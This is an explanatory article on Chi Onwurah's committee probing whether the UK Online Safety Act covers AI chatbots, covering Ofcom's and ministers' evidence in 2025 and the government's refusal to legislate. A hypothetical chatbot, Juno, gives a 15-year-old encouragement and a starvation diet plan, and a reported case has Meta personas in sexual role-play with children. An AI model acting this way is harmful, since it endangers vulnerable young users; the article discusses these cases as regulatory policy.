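# Chi Onwurah's push to close the Online Safety Act's gaps on AI chatbots

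## Which chatbots the Online Safety Act covered in 2025

The *Online Safety Act 2023* (the Act) is a United Kingdom law that requires providers of certain internet services to protect all users from illegal content and children from a wider range of harmful content. Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, enforces it. The Act became law in October 2023 after six years of preparation, mostly before generative AI chatbots were in wide use. These chatbots are programs that use an AI model to answer users in conversation with text or images.

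In 2025 the Online Safety Act covered many AI chatbots but mostly left out closed ones, meaning those that talk to one user, share nothing between users and do not search the live web. That year Dame Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who chairs the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, pressed Ofcom and ministers on whether the Act covered chatbots, and got conflicting answers. *Grokking the Online Safety Act* (Rei-Anderson, 2026) reported that by late February 2026 the government had announced it would seek powers to bring chatbots clearly within the Act.

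### The committee and its chair

The House of Commons appoints the committee to examine the spending, administration and policy of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) and its associated public bodies. DSIT was responsible for the Act during the 2025 hearings. In mid-2025, seven of the committee's eleven members were Labour, two Conservative and two Liberal Democrat. The committee can question ministers, regulators and companies in public, collect written evidence and publish recommendations, but it cannot amend a law or make the government propose one. Parallel Parliament's *Oral Answers to Questions* (2025) records Onwurah telling the Commons on 12 November 2025 that the government had refused her committee's call for legislation.

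At the hearing of 20 May 2025, which her committee published as *Oral evidence: Work of Ofcom* (2025), Onwurah declared that she had worked at Ofcom from about 2003 until her election in 2010. Three weeks earlier, in *Oral evidence: Social media, misinformation and harmful algorithms* (2025), she had declared that one of the witnesses, Ofcom's Mark Bunting, was a former colleague. The committee's report of July 2025, *Social media, misinformation and harmful algorithms* (2025), opposed regulating by technology alone and called for rules based on principles that hold as technology changes. That view is relevant to chatbots because the Act sorts services by what they technically allow people to do.

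Riots in the summer of 2024 prompted the inquiry behind the report. On 29 July an attacker killed three children in Southport, and false claims that he was a Muslim asylum seeker spread on social media. Anti-immigration demonstrations and riots took place across the country between 30 July and 7 August, some of them aimed at mosques and at hotels housing asylum seekers. The committee opened its inquiry that November, as Politics.co.uk's *MPs to investigate links between social media algorithms and spread of harmful, false content* (2024) reported. According to the committee's inquiry page, the remit included generative AI from the start, along with the algorithms that rank content on social media and search engines. Witnesses later told the committee that AI-generated material had bolstered the false claims. The committee therefore considered chatbots as part of a broader question about whether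 the Act would help in the next crisis of this kind.

### Three routes into the Act

The Act has no category for chatbots. It covers user-to-user services, search services, and services that publish pornographic content.

A user-to-user service is one on which a user may encounter content that another user generated, uploaded or shared there. Under section 3 of the Act, a function that allows such sharing is enough, even if nobody uses it and however small a part of the service such content makes up. Under section 55, a bot counts as a user only if it interacts with user-generated content and the provider does not control it. A company's own chatbot is therefore not a user, and a private conversation with it has only one user. The same section treats content that a person makes by applying an automated tool as that person's own. The law firm Taylor Wessing pointed out in *The applicability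 of the Online Safety Act to generative AI* that this test depends on who applies the tool, not on who controls it. A chatbot's reply may well count as the work of the person who prompted it, but it still falls outside the definition if no second user can encounter it.

A search service is, or includes, a search engine. Under Part 12 of the Act, a tool that searches more than one website or database qualifies as a search engine, but a tool that searches just one does not. A search engine does not count as part of a service if somebody controls the engine without controlling the rest of the service. A company whose AI assistant sends queries to another company's engine might argue that this exception applies. That argument looks weak, because Part 12 describes the operations of a search engine as enabling users' requests and generating the responses, which the assistant's own company does.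 Ofcom's guide to scope, *Overview of regulated services*, also counts companies that buy their index of the web from a larger rival as search services.

The Act's pornography provisions are the only ones plainly written with generative AI in mind. Section 79 covers pornographic content that a provider publishes or displays, including content that an automated tool generates in response to a user's prompt, even if only that user sees it, "no matter for how short a time". It excludes text-only content.

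To be covered, a service must also have links with the UK, such as a significant number of UK users. Some services are exempt, including internal business tools, so the Act would not normally cover an assistant that a firm runs only for its own staff. Ofcom said more than 100,000 services were in scope.

Providers of user-to-user and search services must assess the risk of users encountering illegal content, take proportionate steps to reduce that risk, and give users an easy way to report such content. If children are likely to use the service, the provider must also protect them from content that is legal but harmful to them. The Act is strictest about pornography and material that encourages suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. In written evidence to the committee in April 2025, Ofcom put the maximum fine at £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Ofcom's codes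 on illegal content came into force on 17 March 2025, but the children's duties applied only from 25 July, according to the law firm Bristows. The children's duties were therefore not yet in force when Ofcom and ministers gave evidence that spring.

A provider covered only because its service provides pornographic content has far fewer duties. It must use age checks that are "highly effective" at keeping children away from that content, keep a written record of how it does so, and publish a summary of that record. Asking users to state their age does not count as a check. Dame Melanie Dawes, Ofcom's chief executive, told the committee in May 2025 that age verification is the only requirement on pornography publishers of this kind, whereas the illegal-content rules apply in full to sites where users upload the material. The age-check duties were also in force by the end of July 2025, according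 to *The Online Safety Act*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Woodhouse, 2026).

### Ofcom's letter and its later explainer

Ofcom first explained how these definitions apply to chatbots in its *Open letter to UK online service providers regarding Generative AI and chatbots* (2024), published on 8 November, twelve days before the committee's inquiry opened. Two events prompted the letter. A teenager in the United States had died after becoming attached to a chatbot modelled on a *Game of Thrones* character, and users of a chatbot platform had built "virtual clones" of real people and dead children, among them Molly Russell and Brianna Ghey.

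In the letter, Lindsey Fussell, then Ofcom's interim head of online safety, reminded providers that their service was user-to-user if people could share a chatbot's output with other users, talk to it together in a group chat, or make their own chatbots available to others. Tools that searched more than one website or database were search services, and tools that could generate pornographic material needed age checks. She urged companies to prepare at once, with a first risk assessment due by mid-March 2025. She also pointed them to measures in Ofcom's draft codes, such as naming a person accountable for compliance and properly staffing content moderation.

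All of this described which chatbots the Act covered, leaving readers to infer which it did not. Ofcom explained the exclusions thirteen months later, on 18 December 2025, in *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025). It said that a chatbot is not regulated if it meets all three of these conditions: people can interact only with the chatbot and not with other users, it does not search multiple websites or databases when it responds, and it cannot generate pornographic content. Ofcom added that it could act only on harms that the Act covers, that only government and Parliament could change its powers, and that it was supporting the government as it considered possible changes.

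The government had already given a similar account of the law on 25 November 2025, when the minister Baroness Lloyd of Effra answered a written question about chatbot conversations that involve no online search. She said the Act regulates chatbots that let users share content with one another and chatbots that search live websites (Parallel Parliament, *Internet*, 2025).

### One chatbot in five settings

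Suppose a 15-year-old in Leeds asks a chatbot, Juno, how to live on almost no food, and Juno replies with encouragement and a daily plan. Such a reply is the kind of material the Act treats most strictly for children. In 2025, whether anyone had a duty to act on it depended on how Juno's company had built the service.

In the simplest version, Juno is a companion app whose users talk only to Juno. It answers from its trained model alone and produces no pornography. In 2025, the company would have had no duties under the Act for such an app. It did not have to assess the risk that Juno would give such advice, and Ofcom could not fine it for the reply.

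If the app let users design their own versions of Juno and publish them in a library for others to talk to, it would become a user-to-user service, because a character is content that one user uploads and other users encounter. Ofcom reads the Act as also treating whatever a user-made chatbot produces as user-generated content, though section 55 does not deal expressly with a bot that one user designs, another prompts and the company's model runs. On that reading, if one of these characters wrote the diet plan, both the illegal-content duties and the children's duties would apply, and the company would have to assess and reduce the risk of such replies.

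It is less clear whether the Act covered the company's own Juno character, which is in the same app. Ofcom said in its December explainer that chatbots that are part of a user-to-user service are covered. But its guide to scope ties the user-to-user duties to user-generated content, and a chat with a company-run bot may contain none if nobody else can see it.

If Juno instead searches the live web and builds its answer from health websites and patient forums, it is a search service. Ofcom gave nearly the same example in its letter. The company must assess and reduce the risk of users finding illegal content through Juno, and protect children from harmful content there. It is less clear how far those duties extend to replies Juno writes without searching.

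If a closed Juno can also produce pornographic images, the Act covers it for those images. The company must use effective age checks to keep children away from them, even though only the person who typed the prompt ever sees them. The diet plan remains outside the Act. An age check at the entrance to the app would also keep the 15-year-old from the diet plan, but the duty concerns only the pornographic content, so a check on the image tool alone might satisfy it. Sexual conversation in plain text needs no check because section 79 excludes it.

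Finally, the teenager copies the plan from the closed app and posts it on a social network. Nobody had to assess the plan inside the chat, but it becomes regulated content once another user can read it. The network is a user-to-user service and has the same duties towards this post as towards one that a person wrote, while Juno's company still has no such duties.

### Being in scope and being categorised

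None of these outcomes requires Juno to be among the largest services. Size matters when a service already in scope passes certain thresholds and becomes a "categorised service" with additional obligations, as the law firm Osborne Clarke explained in *Digital regulation* (2025). Ministers set the thresholds in the *Threshold Conditions Regulations 2025*, in force from 27 February 2025. The thresholds are based on average monthly UK users, normally over six months.

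| Category | Kind of service | Monthly UK users | Further condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | User-to-user | Over 34 million | Uses a content recommender system |
| 1 (alternative) | User-to-user | Over 7 million | Uses a content recommender system and lets users forward or share other users' content |
| 2A | Search | Over 7 million | Is not a topic-specific search tool that relies on a technical link to other firms |
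| 2B | User-to-user | Over 3 million | Lets users send each other direct messages |

These regulations define a content recommender system as one whose algorithms affect how users encounter each other's content. Categorised services must publish transparency reports at least once a year. Those in Category 1 must also follow their own terms of service consistently when they remove content or ban users. This tier had mostly not been put into practice in 2025. Dawes told the committee in May that Ofcom had yet to finalise its register of categorised services, and Ofcom later planned to publish it in July 2026.

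The committee's report mistakenly treats services covered by the Act as if they all belonged to one of its categories. Its notes on generative AI describe a platform that lets users share content as a "user-to-user service (Category 1)", and one that searches several websites as a search service in Category 2A. But a hobby forum with 200 members in Britain is a user-to-user service with illegal-content duties, and it is far too small for Category 1. An earlier note in the same report gives the thresholds correctly.

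The slip affects the committee's argument, because the committee goes on to treat the categories as the Act's list of high-risk services and objects that AI platforms are not explicitly on it. The thresholds are based on users and functions, not risk, and they apply only to services already in scope. An app where 50,000 people swap Juno characters would be regulated without belonging to any category. A closed Juno with 20 million British users would have no duties under the Act and no category. Putting chatbots into a category would not bring the closed Juno under the Act unless Parliament also changed the definitions that decide which services the Act regulates.

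## What Ofcom and ministers told the committee in April and May 2025

The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee questioned Ofcom twice and a minister once in the spring of 2025, and generative AI took up a small part of each session. On 29 April, the committee held the last evidence session of its inquiry into misinformation. About a dozen of the 94 questions in the transcript concern generative AI. The first panel was Mark Bunting, Ofcom's director of online safety strategy delivery, and John Edwards, the Information Commissioner, who enforces data protection law. Baroness Jones of Whitchurch, the DSIT minister responsible for online safety, followed with Talitha Rowland, the department's director for security and online harm.

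### Ofcom's evidence on 29 April

Most of Bunting's evidence was about misinformation. He agreed with Onwurah that the Act did not deal with the false claim that the Southport attacker was a Muslim immigrant (Q260). His one caveat was a new offence of knowingly sending false information to cause harm. Onwurah asked whether he would like more clarity on that offence (Q262), and Adam Thompson asked whether he would like the Act to cover misinformation in future (Q268). Both times Bunting said this was a matter for government and Parliament.

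Dr Allison Gardner then said the Act would have taken about ten years by the time all the guidelines were out, and asked how Ofcom was responding to generative AI, which had arrived in the meantime (Q285). Bunting said the Act treats AI-generated material that is illegal or harmful to children exactly like any other such material, because the law is technology-neutral. He was less sure about chatbots themselves, calling the legal position "not entirely clear or it is complex". Ofcom thought the Act covered chatbots and character services in some circumstances but not necessarily in all, and merely chatting with one was "probably not a form of interaction captured by the Act". He said Ofcom would keep watching the area, talk to industry, and be happy to help government and Parliament build on the existing law. That offer went a little further than his answers on misinformation, although he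 did not suggest a specific change.

Gardner also asked whether the two regulators had the powers to investigate the data behind generative AI (Q286). Edwards believed that they did, because his office has authority over any processing of personal data, and most of the generative AI products it had seen processed such data. The office had already acted over Snapchat's chatbot because the company did not seem to have done enough to assess its potential impact. Snapchat later satisfied the office that it had done enough.

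Data protection law can therefore apply to a chatbot that has only one user, but it governs the use of personal data, not the chatbot's replies themselves. Earlier in the session, when discussing recommendation algorithms, Edwards had argued that it is unfair for a platform to use a child's data to select material that radicalises the child (Q275). The same argument might extend to a companion app that adapts its replies to what a child has told it, but nobody asked him about that. When Gardner raised a deepfake of Joe Biden telling people not to vote (Q287), Edwards said that his office could not prevent such a fake from spreading and would probably have no jurisdiction over somebody who made it in a personal capacity.

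Onwurah asked Bunting to confirm that large language models (the AI models behind most chatbots), "ChatGPT, and so forth", were not defined in any of the categories of systems that Ofcom and the Act had a responsibility to regulate (Q289). "That is correct," Bunting replied, adding that the Act would capture the models' output where it was shared. Onwurah concluded that the Act covered the outcome but not the actions themselves, "which seems to be a large gap", and Bunting replied, "Correct" (Q290).

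Tom Gordon then asked whether the regulators had the flexibility to keep up with new technology (Q291). Bunting was confident that they did for content that users share with one another, which he said the Act was designed for. But the Act would not cover every harm that new technologies might cause.

### The minister's evidence the same morning

Gardner told the second panel that the Act certainly did not cover generative AI and deepfake imagery, particularly where an issue fell between regulators. She asked whether this was a problem and, if so, how the government intended to fix it (Q314). Jones replied that the government thought the Act did cover generative AI. It was designed to be "future-facing" and technology-neutral, she said, "so it includes AI".

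Onwurah asked how it did that (Q315), and Jones spoke of identifying posts "from wherever they originate". Onwurah then said that the Act covered what generative AI produced but not services such as ChatGPT (Q316). They were not one of its categories, she said, so its requirements on services did not apply to them. Jones accepted that a service had to meet the Act's qualifying conditions, and added that many AI-generated posts came under the Act because of how people shared them.

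Rowland gave the fullest answer of the day. Citing Ofcom's open letter, she listed the three ways a chatbot could come into scope: sharing between users, pornography and web search. She said the Act was "not totally comprehensive", but that it was wrong to suggest it did not capture such services at all. She misstated the web search test, saying a service qualified if it searched "one or more" websites, when the Act requires more than one.

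Jones had not said whether the gap was a problem or how the government would fix it. Gardner then asked about requiring platforms to assess risks (Q317), and Jones called risk assessment the "absolutely fundamental heart" of the Act (Q318). But that duty does not apply to providers of closed chatbots.

Gordon later asked whether the government would legislate on AI systems that generate deepfakes (Q339). Jones pointed to measures in the Data (Use and Access) Bill and the Crime and Policing Bill, and to government-sponsored work on deepfake detection. As she described them, these measures were about fake images and would not help with harmful advice that a chatbot gives to one person in text. On wider reform, she said the priority was to implement the Act first (Q337). Her department was already considering what further steps, if any, it needed to take, and any would put children first.

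### Ofcom's second hearing on 20 May

Three weeks later the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee held a one-off session on Ofcom's work as a whole, with Dame Melanie Dawes and Natalie Black, the director who leads Ofcom's work on AI. Four of the 123 questions in the transcript were about AI regulation, and the others covered subjects ranging from rural broadband to satellites.

Early on, Onwurah asked whether there were online harms that Ofcom could not or should not regulate (Q4). Dawes named legal material harmful to adults, the time people spend online, and addiction. She did not mention chatbots, although Bunting had agreed in April that the Act left a large gap there.

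Dr Lauren Sullivan asked about Ofcom's approach to AI (Q68). Black described it as technology-neutral and focused on outcomes for consumers and markets. She mentioned the open letter on generative AI and offered to discuss it, but nobody asked about it. Sullivan then asked whether Ofcom would use AI to monitor AI (Q69), and Black talked about using it to manage radio spectrum and run consultations.

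Onwurah reminded Dawes that she had told the previous committee that Ofcom could cover its existing remit on AI but would face problems if asked to do more (Q70). Onwurah asked whether that was now happening. Dawes said that Ofcom was not being asked to do more on AI specifically at the moment. Its task was to implement the Act, which required it to pay close attention to generative AI because the technology was changing the services it regulated. She did not think Ofcom would be well placed to regulate AI as such, which would be "too broad and too whole-economy", like regulating electricity 100 or 150 years ago.

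This is a reasonable argument against making Ofcom a general AI regulator, but closing the gap Onwurah identified in April would not require that. Parliament could extend the definition of a regulated service to cover public-facing chatbots without also covering the AI used in banks, hospitals and factories.

Onwurah put it to Dawes that misinformation was not a regulated harm for adults, including when ChatGPT or other AI generated it, and Dawes agreed (Q71). The Act would treat the same lawful falsehood the same way if a person had posted it on Facebook, so this gap is not specific to AI. The position is similar for children. Bunting had told Thompson in April that the Act had no general provision treating misinformation as a harm to them, although it would apply if the material also amounted to something like harassment or abuse (Q267).

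### How far the answers conflict

In one morning, the committee heard Ofcom accept that the Online Safety Act had a large gap and a minister say that the Act covered generative AI. Much of this conflict comes from the difference between content and services. Jones was talking mainly about AI-generated posts, and Bunting had said much the same about AI-generated content at Q285. Neither suggested that the company behind a closed chatbot had duties under the Act.

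Jones's reasoning was weaker than her conclusion about posts. A technology-neutral law applies the same rules however somebody made content or built a service, but it need not cover every service, so the Act can be neutral about AI and still leave out closed chatbots.

Bunting's reply at Q289 is harder to reconcile with Ofcom's own position. The reply was accurate in a narrow sense, because the Act contains no category called "large language models". Onwurah understood it more broadly, and told Jones later that morning that the Act did not cover services such as ChatGPT. On her reading, the reply was wrong by Ofcom's own account. Under the open letter's test, ChatGPT would be a search service whenever it searched the live web. Ofcom had also told the committee in written evidence dated 11 April, 18 days before the hearing, that the Act could apply directly to generative AI tools, depending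 on their functions. Bunting himself had said four questions earlier that the Act covered some chatbots.

The most likely explanation is that he was thinking only of user-to-user services. At Q289 he said the Act would capture a model's output where it was shared, and at Q291 he described the Act as designed for content shared between users. He did not mention that a chatbot could also come under the Act through search or pornography. Onwurah's word "categories" may have added to the confusion, because it could mean either the kinds of service the Act regulates or the size-based categories within them. Rowland, a government official, gave the committee the more accurate account of Ofcom's position.

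Bunting's "Correct" at Q290 may have meant that the gap was large, or only that the Act regulates shared output and not the model. Gardner then overstated Ofcom's position, telling Jones that it had said misinformation was not covered "and it is a gap" (Q314). Ofcom had said that the Act did not generally cover misinformation, but "gap" was Onwurah's word, and she had used it about language models.

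The minister and the regulator did disagree about misinformation, at least in emphasis. Jones said that the codes on illegal content and on children covered misinformation and disinformation (Q309). Bunting and Dawes both said that the Act did not name misinformation as a harm, although particular false posts might break the law. Rowland offered a way to reconcile these accounts, saying that some misinformation is illegal, some is harmful to children, and some breaches the rules that large platforms set for themselves. Rowland's description of the law is fair, and it shows that Jones's statement was too broad.

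In its questions, the committee tended to conflate the Act's exclusion of closed chatbots with its exclusion of most lawful misinformation aimed at adults, which applies to every service. Extending the Act to closed chatbots would not require any chatbot to give adults accurate answers.

### The Molly Rose Foundation's criticism

On the day of the April hearing, Andy Burrows, chief executive of the Molly Rose Foundation, an online safety and suicide prevention charity, called Ofcom's response to the risks of chatbots "muddled and confused". LBC's *Regulation of AI chatbots is ‘muddled and confused’, charity warns* (2025) quoted him as saying that Ofcom had repeatedly declined to state whether chatbots could trigger the Act's illegal-content duties. He said that if the Act had loopholes, Ofcom should "stop dodging the question" and explain how to close them.

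Burrows was responding to a *Wall Street Journal* investigation, which had found that Meta's chatbots and virtual personas would take part in romantic and sexual role-play with users, including children. Meta called the newspaper's testing manipulative and unrepresentative, but changed its products. A persona that Meta runs inside one of its social networks raises the same legal uncertainty as Juno, a company's own character in an app where users also publish characters.

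The article included Bunting's evidence from that morning but no direct reply from Ofcom to Burrows. His charge was partly unfair, because Ofcom had confirmed in an open letter five months earlier that the Act applied to some chatbots, and illegal-content duties follow from that. His charge was more justified for closed chatbots. Ofcom had not specified in the letter what fell outside the Act, and on the day he complained, the best answer it gave Parliament was "probably not".

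The foundation had criticised Ofcom more broadly a few days earlier, when the regulator announced its codes for protecting children. In May, Onwurah read Dawes the foundation's claim that nobody could credibly call Ofcom's implementation of the Act "anything other than a disaster" (Q2). Dawes expressed great respect for Ian Russell, Molly's father, and other campaigning parents, but rejected the view that the codes were weak. She said they represented a huge change in industry practice, and that the proof would come when companies changed their systems and people reported less harm. Her defence concerned the children's codes, and Onwurah did not put the complaint about chatbots to her.

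### What the witnesses agreed to send

The committee asked witnesses at both hearings to send further information. They committed to doing so for most of the requests, but Bunting did not respond at the hearing to the request at Q253, and at Q280 he said only that he might come back with a correction.

| Hearing | Question | From | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 April | Q253 | Ofcom | Why it could not say which companies it had met |
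| 29 April | Q271 | Information Commissioner | Any investigations or enforcement concerning online grooming |
| 29 April | Q276 | Information Commissioner | How organisations that control personal data could help to limit misinformation |
| 29 April | Q280 | Ofcom | Any correction to Bunting's account of its misinformation advisory committee |
| 29 April | Q281 | Ofcom | Whether it planned more guidance on the false communications offence |
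| 29 April | Q296 | Ofcom | Number of staff on its taskforce for small, high-risk platforms |
| 29 April | Q336–337 | Baroness Jones or the culture department | Progress of the Online Advertising Taskforce |
| 20 May | Q25–28, Q67 | Ofcom | Its contacts with companies and other groups, and how others hold it to account |
| 20 May | Q37–45 | Ofcom | Conflict-of-interest rules and staff moves to and from industry |
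| 20 May | Q75–76 | Ofcom | Mobile coverage data, and an update on the Airwave emergency network |
| 20 May | Q92, Q97 | Ofcom | Figures on competing fibre networks, and Openreach's savings from closing the old telephone network |
| 20 May | Q121 | Ofcom | Size thresholds for the fees that online companies would pay |

None of these requests concerned chatbots. Nobody asked Ofcom to say in writing which chatbots the Act left out, or Jones to reconcile her answer with Bunting's. The nearest thing to a follow-up on AI was a letter that Sullivan, one of the questioners, told Dawes she would send about anti-religious hate speech and AI-generated images that show religions in a negative light (Q9).

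All three organisations from the April hearing sent further written evidence, according to the list UK Parliament published with the committee's report. Jones's is SMH0084, the Information Commissioner's is SMH0085 and Ofcom's is SMH0086. The report cites Ofcom's submission when discussing the false communications offence, which Ofcom confirmed would fall outside its advisory committee's remit. The footnote links to Ofcom's evidence but wrongly gives the number of the Commissioner's.

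Ofcom (2025) followed up the May session in a letter dated 25 June, the day the committee formally agreed its report. Ofcom's *Online safety fees and penalties* (2025), a letter dated 26 June, appears from its title to answer Thompson's question about fees. The committee published both letters on 2 July.

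## The committee's call for a new law and the government's refusal

On 11 July 2025 the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee published its report on misinformation, which recommended a new law covering generative AI platforms. Most of the report's seven-page chapter on generative AI is about false material that people make with AI and spread on social media, and very little is about what chatbots tell their users in private.

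The committee had heard that somebody could spend as little as $400 to build a system that analyses the mood of social media users, imitates their profiles and tailors false stories to them. It cited estimates that AI models produce false information in 0.7% to 79% of their outputs, depending on the model and the task. It also said that AI Overviews, Google's summaries of search results, had given inaccurate IQ figures for different nationalities. Google's witness said this broke the company's policies and called the feature experimental.

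The chapter contains no example of a chatbot giving a child dangerous advice. The Google example also fits poorly with a complaint about services the Act leaves out, because Google runs a search service and so already had duties under the Act.

### The finding of "contradiction and confusion"

The committee argued in paragraph 70 that the Act handles generative AI badly because it regulates "at a technology and content level" when it should be based on principles or outcomes. The committee quoted written evidence from a former MP, who explained that under outcome-based regulation, regulators would specify the result platforms must achieve and let them choose the technology.

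The committee then contrasted two answers from its April hearing. Mark Bunting of Ofcom had called the legal position on chatbots "not entirely clear", while Baroness Jones, the minister, had said the Act covered generative AI. In paragraph 75 the committee concluded that there appeared to be "contradiction and confusion between regulators and government" about the Act. It expected senior Ofcom officials and ministers to be "fully aligned". It criticised Ofcom more harshly than the government, saying the regulator had at times seemed complacent and had slipped into mediating between industry and consumers.

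Those two answers were largely about different things. The committee had better evidence in its own transcript, where Bunting agreed with Onwurah that the Act left "a large gap", but it did not quote that exchange in the chapter. A footnote there lists the three ways a chatbot can come under the Act, but the committee does not say plainly anywhere in the chapter which chatbots are left out.

### The four duties

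In paragraph 76 the committee asked for legislation to bring generative AI platforms into line with other services at high risk of "producing or spreading" illegal or harmful content. The word "producing" is important because a closed chatbot can produce such content but doesn't spread it from one user to another. The committee listed four duties, each of which would have changed the legal position of Juno, the imaginary companion app that gave a 15-year-old a plan for living on almost no food.

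| Proposed duty on the platform | Effect on a closed Juno |
|---|---|
| Assess the risks of different kinds of prompt and reply, including whether they could produce or spread illegal, harmful or misleading material, and report the results to Ofcom | The company would have to examine how Juno answers questions about extreme dieting and report the risk |
| Explain to Ofcom how the model curates content and responds to sensitive topics, and what guardrails prevent content that is illegal or harmful to children | The company would have to say which safeguards should have stopped the diet plan |
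| Provide user safeguards such as feedback, complaints and flagging of outputs | The teenager or a parent could report the reply |
| Prevent children from accessing inappropriate or harmful outputs | The company would have to keep such plans from a 15-year-old |

The proposal left many details to the government. It did not define a generative AI platform, but elsewhere in the report the committee defined a platform as an online service that hosts content. That describes a social network better than a closed chatbot, although the committee clearly had ChatGPT in mind. The committee also did not say what "inappropriate" would mean for children of different ages, whether small companies would have the same duties as large ones, or what penalties would apply.

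The committee also made two related recommendations. Paragraph 77 would require generative AI providers to give independent safety researchers information about their training data, safety mechanisms and the objectives for which they optimise their models. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 had already created powers to open regulated services to such research, but these apply to a generative AI provider only if the Online Safety Act covers its service. Paragraph 78 would require platforms to label AI-generated media automatically, with metadata and visible watermarks that nobody could remove. Labels might help people recognise a deepfake, but they would not help a teenager who already knows that Juno is a machine.

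The children's charity 5Rights supported the call for legislation. In *Inquiry finds UK Government must regulate GenAI and close online safety loopholes*, 5Rights said the committee was echoing demands that the charity and other groups had already made.

### Onwurah's statement to the Commons

Onwurah presented the findings to the House of Commons on 17 July, in a statement reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Social Media* (2025). She told MPs that the Act was out of date and failed to deal adequately with "ChatGPT, deep fakes and synthetic misinformation". She said the committee had met "confusion and contradiction at high levels" when it questioned regulators and the government, and that the online safety regime had "some major holes".

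In her speech, she asked only for visible labelling of AI content and more transparency about how the technology works when she addressed AI. She did not mention the proposed law on generative AI platforms or its four duties. The summary at the front of the committee's report also omits them, so an MP who relied on the summary and the speech would not have learned that the committee wanted Ofcom to supervise chatbots.

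None of the six MPs who questioned Onwurah asked about chatbots. Liz Twist, a Labour MP, came closest when she raised suicide and self-harm material and the difficulty of regulating emerging technologies. Onwurah's reply was about social media algorithms. Dr Allison Gardner, a member of the committee, asked about labelling AI content. The Deputy Speaker had told MPs to direct their questions to Onwurah, not the minister, so the government did not have to respond that day.

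Onwurah also told the House, citing her six years at Ofcom, that "regulating technology does not work". This is in some tension with recommending a law about one technology. The committee could reply that the four duties it proposes concern risks and results, whatever model a company uses. But a law covering any public service that answers people automatically would fit her principle better than one that applies only to generative AI.

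### The free-speech objection

The committee asked for risk assessments covering "illegal, harmful or misleading content". Much misleading content is lawful, so someone could want Ofcom to stop chatbots from coaching children in self-starvation and still object to its examining how often chatbots make lawful but misleading statements.

The inquiry received evidence from Big Brother Watch and the Free Speech Union, which both campaign on such questions. Citing both groups and the charity Glitch, the committee noted concerns that the National Security Online Information Team, a government unit that monitors false narratives online, monitored lawful political speech and lacked oversight. In response, it recommended putting the unit on a statutory footing, with Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee overseeing it. The dispute was about officials monitoring people's posts rather than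 about chatbots, but it raises the same worry about the state assessing lawful speech as misinformation.

The Free Speech Union objected to the committee that the inquiry's questions seemed to presuppose that misinformation and algorithms cause far more harm than anyone has demonstrated. The committee still cited evidence from the union and two academics when it wrote that AI-generated content had bolstered misinformation during the 2024 riots.

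The committee answers such objections with its principle of free and safe expression, under which neither government nor companies "should be arbiters of truth". The principle would allow restrictions only where they are proportionate and necessary to protect national security, public safety or health, or to prevent disorder and crime. This limits the reasons for restricting speech but does not settle who decides that a statement is false. For social media, the committee relied on fact-checkers, and platforms would show a post to fewer people based on their findings. It proposed no equivalent for chatbots.

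The four duties are milder than the objection might suggest, because a platform would have to block only outputs unsuitable for children. It would have to tell Ofcom how far it can produce misleading content, but adults could still get false answers. The risk to speech is more indirect. A company that must explain to a regulator how its model "responds to sensitive topics" might make the model evasive about lawful political questions. Deleting the word "misleading" from the risk assessment duty would answer much of the objection without weakening the protection for Juno's 15-year-old.

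### The responses of 17 October

The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee published the government's and Ofcom's responses on 17 October. The government refused to legislate on generative AI platforms. According to a summary by the law firm Lewis Silkin, *Online safety, generative AI and misinformation* (2026), ministers said the Act already regulated AI-generated content and services. The firm contrasted this with Ofcom's evidence that the law was "not entirely clear".

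The government's claim was true of AI-generated posts and some chatbots, but not of most closed chatbots. The committee had complained in July about this confusion, and the government answered by repeating Jones's argument from April.

Another law firm, Wiggin, reported that the government also pointed to work by Ofcom and the AI Security Institute, a research body within DSIT that tests advanced AI models. Neither could close the gap, because Ofcom had no powers over services outside the Act and the institute is not a regulator. Wiggin found that the response contained much discussion but few commitments, and that much of it defended Ofcom against the committee's criticism.

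According to UKTN's *Government is leaving the public ‘exposed’ to digital misinformation crisis* (2025), the government also argued that the Act already dealt with the worst misinformation, which it identified as the kind that affects children, and that going further could damage freedom of expression. Free expression is a serious reason not to regulate lawful falsehoods, but a much weaker reason to leave a companion app free to give a child a starvation diet. The committee had put both problems into one recommendation, so the government could reject it without dealing with them separately.

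Ofcom also resisted new obligations for generative AI, according to MLex's *UK government, online regulator reject call for tougher rules for algorithms* (2025). This is surprising because Bunting had agreed in April that there was a large gap and had offered to help the government build on the existing law. MLex reported that Ofcom and the government both reasoned that existing powers and frameworks were enough. Ofcom may have meant only that its powers were adequate for the services it already regulated, which would fit better with what it said before and afterwards.

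Onwurah replied publicly the same day. PoliticsHome's *There'll Be More Southport-Style Riots If Government Doesn't Tackle Misinformation, Committee Warns* quoted her saying the committee "is not convinced by this argument" that the Act covered generative AI. She said the technology was developing so fast that more would clearly be needed to tackle its effects on misinformation. She was disappointed by the lack of commitment on AI regulation and digital advertising, and asked why the government and Ofcom had agreed with most of the committee's conclusions but not accepted its recommendations.

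Onwurah kept to the subject of misinformation in her response, though naming a kind of chatbot that the Act did not cover would have answered the government more directly. Azzurra Moores of the fact-checking charity Full Fact also focused on misinformation, calling the government's tone "business-as-usual" and saying the public remained exposed to future crises.

### From "already covers" to "some chatbots"

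Ministers had described the law more carefully in written answers than they did in the October response. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) records that on 4 August the government told a member of the House of Lords that the Act regulated generative AI services that let users share content or that searched live websites, including services where people publish their own chatbots. The peer had also asked whether protecting children required further guidance or legislation. The government replied only that it would "not hesitate to strengthen the law further".

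In September, Liz Kendall became Technology Secretary and Kanishka Narayan joined her department as minister for AI and online safety. Asked whether the rules protected people from harmful advice by chatbots, Narayan said on 13 October, in an answer also on Parallel Parliament, that chatbot services "regulated under the Online Safety Act" had to protect all users from illegal content and children from harmful content. This was accurate but avoided the issue of whether enough chatbots were regulated. He too promised not to hesitate to act.

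The government conceded more on 12 November, 26 days after its refusal. In Commons questions, an MP told Narayan that chatbots were prompting young people to harm and kill themselves. According to Westminster Brief, he replied that "some chatbots" were in scope, and that Kendall had commissioned work so that the government could examine any gaps and act on them.

Onwurah spoke next, reminding him of the conflicting evidence and of the government's refusal to put generative AI "under the same categorisation as other high-risk services". She asked when the Act covered advice from a chatbot, and whether there would be enforcement. In mentioning categorisation, she repeated the committee report's mistake about the Act's categories. Her question about advice was more relevant, and came closer to the problem of closed chatbots than her reply in October had.

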